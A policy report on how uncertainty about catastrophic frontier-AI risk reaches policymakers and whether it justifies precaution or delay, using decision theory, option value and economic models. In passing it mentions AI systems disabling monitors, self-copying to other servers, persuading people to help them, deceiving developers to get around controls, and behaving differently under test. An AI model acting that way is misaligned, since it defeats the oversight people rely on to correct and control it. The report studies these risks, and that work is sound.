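# Communicating uncertainty about frontier AI risk to policymakers: does it lead to precaution or delay?

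## What is uncertain about frontier AI risk, and how do policymakers hear about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming or answering scientific questions. Some of the researchers who build and study these models warn of catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or human extinction. They cannot say precisely how likely that harm is, and they disagree with one another about it. Policymakers (the legislators, ministers, officials and negotiators who make or directly shape public decisions) therefore have to decide how to respond to a warning that comes with an admission of doubt.

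### The harms and their size

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of advanced AI by how the harm would come about, and three routes are relevant here. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. In systemic failure, harm builds up as many AI systems spread through society or interact with each other, without a malicious user or a single faulty model causing it.

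"Catastrophic" can describe events of very different sizes. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of frontier models, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), further limits the term to incidents in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades control. This definition excludes slow systemic failure. Human extinction would involve more than a hundred million times as many casualties as the legal minimum. Two witnesses who both call a risk catastrophic can have such different events in mind that policymakers can't usefully compare their doubts without first asking which event each means.

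### Four things that "uncertain" can mean

Risk analysts distinguish chance from lack of knowledge. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, remains even when one knows everything relevant, as with the toss of a fair coin. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions evidence that AI models keep up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Further study can make that figure more precise, but it will not show whether a model will keep up the behaviour on its next run.

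Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle reduce. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) lists better data, better models and structured questioning of experts among the remedies. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. That question has a factual answer, and better experiments would reduce the uncertainty about it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic and attributes it to missing historical data, large gaps in risk analysis and unequal access to information. The last cause matters especially to a legislature, which may not know something that a company already knows. A disclosure rule can fix that without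 any new science.

Sometimes the probabilities themselves are unknown. This is called ambiguity, and it is best thought of as a severe lack of knowledge. Under what *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) calls deep uncertainty, people can list several plausible outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood. Loss of control over AI is an example. Researchers can describe an AI system that disables its monitors, one that copies itself to other servers and one that persuades a person to help it, but they have no record of past catastrophes to show which is most likely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that in frontier AI nobody can even list all the outcomes, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. This limits what AI policy can borrow from older fields such as reliability engineering, where components fail often enough for engineers to estimate probabilities.

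Expert disagreement is a form of uncertainty, even though each expert may feel quite sure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats a summary of three expert positions on loss of control within the next several years: some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it is severe enough to deserve attention. The last two groups might well want the same law, so the spread in their estimates can overstate their disagreement about policy.

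Evidence could settle disputes about frontier AI risk that turn on facts, but not those that turn on values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes debates between opposing speakers, including Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI. The speakers disagreed mainly about how the technology will behave and whether people could recover from its failures. Both are questions of fact, though the answers might come too late to be useful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in successive rounds. Its 272 experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, but their disagreement about who should bear responsibility was largely about values.

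### Probability and confidence in it

Suppose one coin has been tossed ten thousand times and landed heads on half the tosses, while a second is an unchecked coin from a stranger's pocket. A sensible person puts the probability of heads at 50% for both, but ten heads in a row should hardly change her estimate for the first coin and should change her estimate for the second a good deal. The two estimates differ in analytic confidence, which is how sound a basis a person has for a probability, as distinct from the probability itself. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses the unchecked coin to illustrate lack of knowledge.

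Public argument about AI tends to run on the probability alone, often as a "p(doom)", an expert's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Lohn shows with some simple arithmetic what such a figure can hide. He splits an expert's judgement into three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then

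p = C / (C + N)

and ignorance drops out of the sum. An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 arrives at 25%. So does an expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first claims to know all that matters and finds safety three times as likely as disaster. The second has almost no evidence either way, and can rule out catastrophe only to the extent of 0.003.

A minister who hears "25%" cannot tell which of the two experts gave the estimate. More research would not change the first expert's judgement, so the minister may as well decide now. It could change the second expert's, which is a reason to do the research and perhaps to be careful in the meantime. The shares are Lohn's own illustration, since nobody had put the extra questions to real experts, and he concedes that asking for them is also an attempt to quantify the unknowable. Even so, the minister would learn more from a rough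 answer than from the percentage alone.

### How expert judgements reach policymakers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, wrote in its first report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials depend on what others tell them, mainly through open letters, surveys, official scientific reports, testimony and briefings, and AI companies' safety documents.

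Most signatories of open letters are prominent scientists and company heads. A text that hundreds of them will sign has to be short, and its drafters first cut what the signatories would dispute: how likely the harm is, when it would happen, and what governments should do. The 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war is a single sentence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nonetheless cites it in support of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. Signatures can show agreement that a risk deserves priority, but not how probable the risk is or what people who declined to sign think.

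Surveys collect the views of working researchers, often thousands of them, most of whom are unknown to the public. The wording of the question and the spread of the answers get lost when the results are passed on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers answered one 2023 question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority of high answers pulls the mean up, so an advocate can quote whichever number suits their case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts also never state a time frame. A risk over five years is a different claim from the same percentage over a century.

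Official scientific reports come from appointed groups, such as the UN panel or the more than 100 experts who contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Neither group recommends policies. The UN panel's report doesn't show individual dissent, because its members affirm a broad consensus and none of them has to endorse every point. More nuance can be lost when the findings are presented publicly. When the UN panel launched its report in July 2026, its members wrote in the executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release from the United Nations (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in his own name that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is stronger because it moves the burden of proof towards those who call the technology safe.

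Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, presented the absence of guarantees as a warning from the panel. Another Reuters summary, published in The Standard as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, attributed it to Bengio. Secretary-General António Guterres went furthest, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As a political leader, Guterres is free to draw that conclusion, but an official who followed only the news coverage would have had trouble distinguishing the panel's findings from his advice.

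In testimony and private briefings, policymakers hear directly from one person, such as a scientist, an executive, a civil servant or a think-tank analyst. Unlike the reader of a letter, a committee can ask follow-up questions. Lohn suggests asking how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. But one witness is a poor guide to the range of opinion among people who did not appear, and the written record may omit the witness's doubts. In the findings at the start of Senate Bill 53, California's legislators cite testimony from hearings on AI advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk", but they do not say there how likely the witnesses thought the risk was or whether any of them disagreed.

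Company safety documents come from the people with the best access to the models. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions. Outsiders therefore see a company's conclusions but may never see the test results behind them. Even complete results would leave doubt, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and performance before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

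### Precaution, delay and evidence-seeking policy

Governments that rely on these channels face what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* and the International AI Safety Report both describe as an evidence dilemma. They can act early on thin evidence, and perhaps entrench a useless rule, or wait for evidence that may come too late.

A precautionary policy limits or prepares for a harm before there is conclusive evidence that it will occur. Delay means putting off a measure for the stated reason that the evidence is not yet good enough. A parliament that drops an AI bill because it fears the bill would reduce investment is not delaying in this sense, even if the result for AI companies is the same.

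Evidence-seeking policy is a rule whose main purpose is to produce information about a risk, such as mandatory testing or incident reporting. Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident listed in the law require that harm has already happened. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises the risk, can lead to a report before anyone is hurt. The law therefore provides little opportunity for early warning of a risk whose first clear instance might be the catastrophe itself.

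Evidence-seeking policy can serve as precaution or delay. It is a modest form of precaution because it means acting on thin evidence, but it becomes delay when it replaces a stronger measure that a government would rather postpone. Its role depends largely on whether anyone has decided in advance what the reports would trigger. Reports reduce lack of knowledge and may identify more things that can go wrong, but they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from chance or settle disagreements about values.

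For the same reason, "willingness to act" means little unless the act is specified. A reporting duty takes developers some staff time, and society would lose little if the danger proved imaginary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concerns a far more drastic measure, an international halt on the way to AI that would greatly exceed human abilities. If the danger proved imaginary after a halt, the world would have given up whatever benefits the technology had to offer. A minister could therefore support the reporting duty and reject the halt while holding the same view of the risk. A poll or experiment that measures only support for "action" on AI cannot detect this, and two studies that specify different acts can reach opposite results without contradicting each other.

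Similar laws can require different amounts of evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's definition, a "foreseeable and material risk", with the version of New York's RAISE Act then before legislators, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Expert testimony that a catastrophe is possible, but that nobody can say how likely it is, might meet California's standard but could hardly meet New York's.

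## Does uncertainty justify acting sooner or waiting?

A policymaker who learns that experts are unsure about a danger may become more careful or put off a decision. Either reaction can be reasonable. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, helps tell when each one is. Much depends on what the experts are unsure about and whether anyone will find out in time.

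### Doubt about probability and doubt about severity

The usual way to compare options under uncertainty is by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an official finds two estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe equally credible, one of 1% and one of 19%, and the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 1 unit on the first estimate and 19 on the second, which averages to 10. It would also be 10 if every expert had said 10%. By this measure, an official who must decide once, with no prospect of learning more, should make the same decision whether the experts are divided in this way or all agree on 10%.

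This changes if the official can learn more before deciding. Doubt about a probability matters to a decision only to the extent that someone can resolve it in time to choose differently. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and removes the risk completely. It is worth buying if the risk is 10% or 19%, but not if it is 1%, because the expected loss is then only 1. If a quick study could reveal the right estimate before anything happened, the official would buy the safeguard half the time and accept the 1% risk the other half, at an average cost of 1.5. Without the study the official pays 2, so the study is worth up to 0.5.

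Doubt about severity is another matter, because it can raise the expected loss even if nobody will ever learn more. This happens when damage grows faster than its cause. Suppose damage is the square of severity. A certain severity of 10 does damage of 100. If the severity is 0 or 20 with equal chance, the average severity is still 10, but the damage is 0 or 400, which averages 200. In general, for a severity T,

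E[T²] = (mean of T)² + variance of T

so a wider spread around the same mean adds directly to the expected damage.

Climate economists use this formula, which implies that better knowledge can weaken the case for action. *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to two reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Both reports estimate how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the 2021 report narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. In the model, the amount a policymaker would pay to prevent all climate damage rises with E[T²], the expected value of the warming T squared. The last column below follows from the distributions that Freeman and colleagues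 fitted.

| Policymaker's beliefs | Mean warming (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | E[T²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the 2013 report as it stands | 3.2 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Adopts the 2021 report as it stands | 3.3 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Doubter, before reading either | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Doubter, after reading only the 2013 report | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Doubter, after reading only the 2021 report | 3.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

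A policymaker who adopts the IPCC's view would pay less after the 2021 report, even though the mean warming estimate rose slightly. Paying less would be neither irrational nor complacent, because very high temperatures have become less likely and the expected damage has therefore fallen.

Most policymakers already have opinions when they read a report, and for them the result can reverse. Freeman and colleagues model a doubter who starts out less worried than the IPCC and updates on its reports using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. After the 2013 report, this person expects more warming but is slightly less willing to pay, whereas the 2021 report makes the same person clearly more willing. Willingness to pay rises if the experts' central estimate is high enough compared with the doubter's starting beliefs. The experts' own uncertainty does not affect whether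 it rises. More confident experts pull the doubter's estimate further towards theirs, but they also further reduce the probability the doubter gives to extreme warming, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

Little of this applies to a "p(doom)". For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, narrowing the range around its probability doesn't change the expected loss if the average stays the same. The squared-damage argument needs a quantity like temperature and a curve that links it to harm, and for AI there is no agreed candidate for either. The curve also has to flatten at the top of the scale, since nothing is worse for humanity than extinction. If damage in the earlier example could not exceed 100, a certain severity of 10 would still cause damage of 100, but an even chance of 0 or 20 would cause an average of only 50, so uncertainty about severity would lower the expected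 damage. The argument works best for AI harms well short of extinction, such as cyberattacks that disable one service after another.

### The race between harm and evidence

When officials can act either now or later, the better choice depends on whether the evidence will arrive before the harm. Suppose the risk has a 0.1 probability of being real. If it is real and no safeguard is in place, the loss is 100. The safeguard costs 2 and prevents that loss. Let q be the probability that, if the risk is real, the harm comes before the evidence.

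Acting now costs 2. Waiting costs nothing if the risk is unreal. If it is real, the official loses 100 with probability q, and otherwise sees the evidence in time and pays 2 for the safeguard after all. The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [100q + 2(1 − q)] = 0.2 + 9.8q

which is below 2 only if q is below about 18%. At a q of 5%, waiting costs 0.69 and is plainly the better choice. At 50% it costs 5.1, and waiting is a bad gamble even though the risk is probably imaginary.

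Acting early costs less on average if the safeguard can be repealed. Suppose the official can recover half its cost if the risk turns out not to be real. Acting now then costs 2 in the one case out of ten where the risk is real and 1 in the other nine, or 1.1 on average, and waiting is better only if q is below about 9%. This is a reason to write expiry dates and review clauses into early AI laws, provided that governments use them.

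The two experts described earlier would give different advice. At one expert's estimate of 19%, the limit on q falls to about 9% if nothing can be recovered. At the other's estimate of 1%, the safeguard isn't worth adopting, even for an official who is certain that the harm would come first.

An evidence-seeking policy works by lowering q. If mandatory testing cut q from 30% to 10%, the cost of waiting would fall from 3.14 to 1.18, and waiting with tests would beat acting now as long as the tests cost less than 0.82. But this calculation assumes that officials act on the evidence once they have it. If they do so only half the time, because of lobbying, an election or demands for more evidence, waiting costs at least 5.1, even if the evidence is certain to arrive first. A government therefore gains very little by waiting for evidence if it can't commit to acting on bad news.

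Climate modellers have found much the same pattern in far more complex models. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be optimal when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Climate scientists can judge both speeds from temperature records, but for loss of control over AI, q is a guess. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about delay because they guess q differently.

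### Option value and the two kinds of irreversibility

Delaying a choice that can't be undone has value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this point about developments that destroy a natural area, and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them somewhat. They called this value quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

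Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods, and a small example shows how it works. A dam in a valley would yield 20 in the second period. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth 0 or 30, with equal chance, and people will learn which at the start of that period. A planner who ignores the coming information compares 20 with the valley's average value of 15, and prefers the dam. A planner who keeps the valley for now can build later if it proves worthless and get 20, or leave it alone if it proves precious and get 30. That averages 25. The difference between 25 and 20 is the option value:

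option value = E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley])

Building at once makes sense only if the dam earns more than 5 extra in the first period. The value can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Fisher then shows that this is the same quantity business economists use to explain why a firm should hesitate before building a factory it could not resell. The mathematics therefore supports whichever choice leaves more options open, whether or not that choice protects nature or safety. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. But a government that forces an industry to rebuild its data centres, or drives its researchers abroad, may not get the money or the researchers back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Since both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value,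 it is more useful to compare how large each loss would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Human extinction is irreversible, whereas most legislatures can repeal a reporting duty.

Even if only the harm is irreversible, the prospect of scientific progress gives reasons both for and against prevention today. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that face the same risk from a product whose harm depends on total consumption over time, as with carbon dioxide. One society expects better science and the other expects none. The first has a reason to relax now because it will be able to adapt later, which makes it in effect richer. It also has a reason to be careful now, because bad news could force it into painful changes and it will want something in reserve.

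Which reason wins depends on society's attitude to risk, as described by a utility function v. Two measures matter:

risk aversion A = −v″ / v′  
prudence P = −v‴ / v″

Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, while prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. The prospect of better science justifies more prevention today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the most common family of utility functions, that means a relative risk aversion below 1, and the published estimates that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100. When they simulated a society with a value of 0.5, improving the expected science cut today's consumption of the risky product from 10 to 4, and to under 2 if the stock of pollution was also irreversible. With a value of exactly 1, better science made no difference unless the pollution was irreversible. With a value of 2 and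 no irreversibility, society consumed more of the risky product today when it expected better science.

Gollier and Treich later wrote that the rule of keeping more options open when uncertainty is greater fits the irreversibility effect but has a weak economic basis overall, because of these other effects. Much of the consumption model may not apply to AI, where the harm may come from a single release or training run rather than a slowly growing stock. But the result does undercut a common form of argument, because expecting to know more in a few years is not in itself a reason to wait or to hurry.

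### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have started to apply these ideas to AI, and they disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how society finds out that a technology is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can move its industries one by one from an old technology to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may or may not be headed for a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some industries will be unable to switch back, such as schools that have come to depend on language models. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman chose an initial probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. With those numbers, two decades without a disaster lower the probability to about 8%.

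The best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because they assume that its potential for damage grows with its abilities. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to cases where the damage is large. The 40-year figure rests on illustrative numbers, including a 20% risk that is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

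Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets nearly the opposite advice. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the more they use it the sooner they find out. Waiting then teaches nothing. Let full use of AI bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 5, with the second period counting for 0.9 of the first. Without learning, adoption pays only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If people can adopt, discover the harm and withdraw, the expected payoff at a probability of harm μ is

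1 − 5μ + 0.9(1 − μ)

which is positive up to about 32%. (The general formula in the January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where this expression requires a plus, and so gives too high a limit.) Between 20% and 32%, adoption brings an expected loss in the first period, but a planner should accept that loss for the sake of what people will learn.

If nobody can withdraw, the lesson from full adoption comes too late to use and the limit goes back to 20%, though Gans finds that limited adoption may still be worthwhile. He says he mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Society survives such harms and can learn from them, but relying on a catastrophe for lessons is much harder to justify. His argument applies to catastrophic risk to the extent that limited use produces smaller warning incidents, and that these resemble a catastrophe closely enough to be informative.

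Time is also worth more if someone uses it to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research into more capable models and research into safety. The main unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In this scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead.

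The final model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the extra year brings the time available to 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. A policy of doing safety research first and then resuming development requires somewhat higher productivity. At the minimum productivity it requires, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

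These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, so the reasoning is more useful than the figures. If nobody does safety research during a pause, the pause postpones the risk from building stronger models without reducing it, and the models already in use remain dangerous. Officials who slow AI down because they are uncertain therefore also need a view on what the extra time will produce.

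Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both as time passes and as the technology is used. They add a regulator who knows no more than the company does, and a company that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society at large. They propose capping how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, with the regulator revising the cap as information comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however its interests differ from society's within those assumptions. In the model, a company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does so because of something it has learned, and its restraint benefits society too. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy partway through.

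The proof doesn't establish where the limit should be. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. But hindsight is a weak test, because a safeguard against a 10% risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, even when adopting it was the right decision.

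### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The arguments so far all need a probability of some kind. Under ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown, one alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) is a law professor's reply to two computer scientists who doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on extinction. It calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin.

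In the timing example, the worst result of acting is a cost of 2 and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 100, so officials following maximin would act. They would do the same if the risk were one in a million, when the expected loss from waiting would be at most 0.0001. To avoid paying for protection against every conceivable disaster, Tokson reserves the approach for catastrophic risks that are "nontrivial". That is sensible, but judging which risks are trivial takes at least a rough estimate of their probability, though not a precise one.

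The precautionary principle is the best-known legal expression of this way of thinking. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1995 French law that Gollier and colleagues quote similarly requires that measures have an acceptable cost. This modest form of the principle rules out one excuse for delay but leaves officials to weigh the measure itself. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity must first show that it is safe.

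The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the classic objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that precaution has risks of its own. A rule that keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe also lets patients die for lack of it. If the principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on the dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the others.

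The objection applies to AI with little change. Suppose a country would lose 2 by halting its own AI research, and a less careful rival might then build the dangerous system first, causing a loss of 100. The worst case is now a loss of 102 if the country halts and 100 if it carries on. Maximin therefore favors carrying on, however unlikely it is that the rival would build the system first. Advocates on either side can get the result they want from the rule if they can think up a bad enough scenario.

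One reply restricts the principle to the cases where it makes most sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows conditions from John Rawls, who had defended maximin for choosing the basic rules of a society. On his view, decision-makers should use maximin when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the outcome it guarantees, and face other options that could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the most far-fetched scenarios. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI, because people who expect AI to cure diseases or end poverty care very much about those gains.

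Daniel Steel offers a second reply, based on consistency, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, and that nobody should recommend one that the same standard of evidence would rule out as too dangerous. On this view, officials must apply the same standard of evidence to both the risks of AI and the risks of restricting it. Sunstein himself came to accept a limited principle for catastrophic harms that takes the downsides of precautions into account.

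Even after these replies, the objection is much stronger against drastic measures than modest ones. A halt to AI research could plausibly cause a disaster of its own, but it is hard to see how a duty to report incidents would. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich also warn that groups can exploit a lack of evidence for their own ends, for instance to keep out foreign competitors. They list ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, among the effects that could support the precautionary principle, but whether officials have this aversion is an empirical question.

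### When several parties must act together

The calculations so far have a single decision-maker choosing for everyone. Frontier AI involves rival companies and states, and one country's restraint may achieve little if the others continue. Among rivals, uncertainty has an effect that those calculations leave out.

Suppose ten players each lose 20 if their joint contributions fall short of a danger point, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1. If everyone knows that the danger point is 150 and the other nine have given 15 each, the tenth player's 15 units decide whether the group reaches it. Giving them costs 15 and saves 20, so the tenth player gives. The players still need to trust one another to contribute, but none of them gains by holding back when the others have given their share.

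Now suppose the danger point could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit contributed reduces the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 2 to the group but only 0.20 to the player who pays 1 for it. Each player therefore does better by keeping the money, and the group moves towards a disaster that all of them would pay to avoid. A single planner in charge of all ten players' money would respond to the same uncertainty by contributing up to the top of the range.

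Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in laboratory games about climate change. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that groups who knew where the danger point lay usually stayed on the safe side of it. Cooperation collapsed when the location was uncertain, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) varied the width of the range in which the danger point could lie. Behaviour changed sharply at a certain width, below which groups often avoided the disaster and above which they almost never did. In the example above, that width is 20 units, because an extra unit is then worth exactly what it costs the giver.

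So it matters what experts are uncertain about. These results suggest that negotiators can still cooperate if they don't know whether an AI catastrophe would kill thousands or millions. But if they don't know how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, each has an incentive to let development go a little further and hope it stays under control. Research that narrows uncertainty about this threshold might not improve cooperation at all until the uncertainty is small enough, and then improve it a great deal.

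The players in these games risked modest sums, had equal stakes and faced no competitor who would profit from their restraint. The last difference probably makes the AI case harder. A country that contributes too little to a climate target saves money, while one that presses on with AI may also hope for a military or commercial lead. Gollier and Treich (2003) similarly argue, from theory alone, that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is global. However, a few companies and two or three states account for most frontier AI, and they can monitor one another more closely than nearly two hundred countries can. There may also be no sharp danger point. In Gan's model, risk rises steadily with capability, and if that is closer to the truth, negotiators will have no clear threshold to agree on, however much the science improves.

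## Can a single probability of catastrophe guide policy?

An official needs a probability of catastrophe to compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected loss it would prevent. A single estimate, often called p(doom), can serve this purpose only if it refers to a clearly defined outcome and the official has reason to rely on it.

### How experts arrive at a p(doom)

Many of the best-known probability estimates each come from a single remark. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites this alongside a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

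Survey respondents don't have to defend their answers either. By contrast, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on other questions) spent months writing down their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

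A percentage alone doesn't specify the event or the date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions the superforecasters' 0.38% alongside 30.5% from a group of nine forecasters. The lower figure is for extinction by 2100 and the higher is for AI killing most of humanity by 2200, so some unknown part of the eightyfold gap comes from the difference between the questions. One person's figure can also vary with the source. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 10–20%.

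A single probability of catastrophe leaves out what the expert expects governments to do. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If officials take such a forecast as a reason not to restrict the technology, they make false the assumption that made the forecast optimistic. A legislature would learn more from two estimates of the risk, one with a particular law and one without it.

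### Three ways to justify the number

In 2024 two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, used their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to make the case against such numbers in an essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so a forecaster whose number supports the limit must be able to explain that number. They consider three kinds of explanation and find all three inadequate for AI.

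The first is induction from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to make the related argument that anyone who puts a probability on a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. Classing the event as a "new technology going wrong" suggests a different number than classing it as a "species-level catastrophe".

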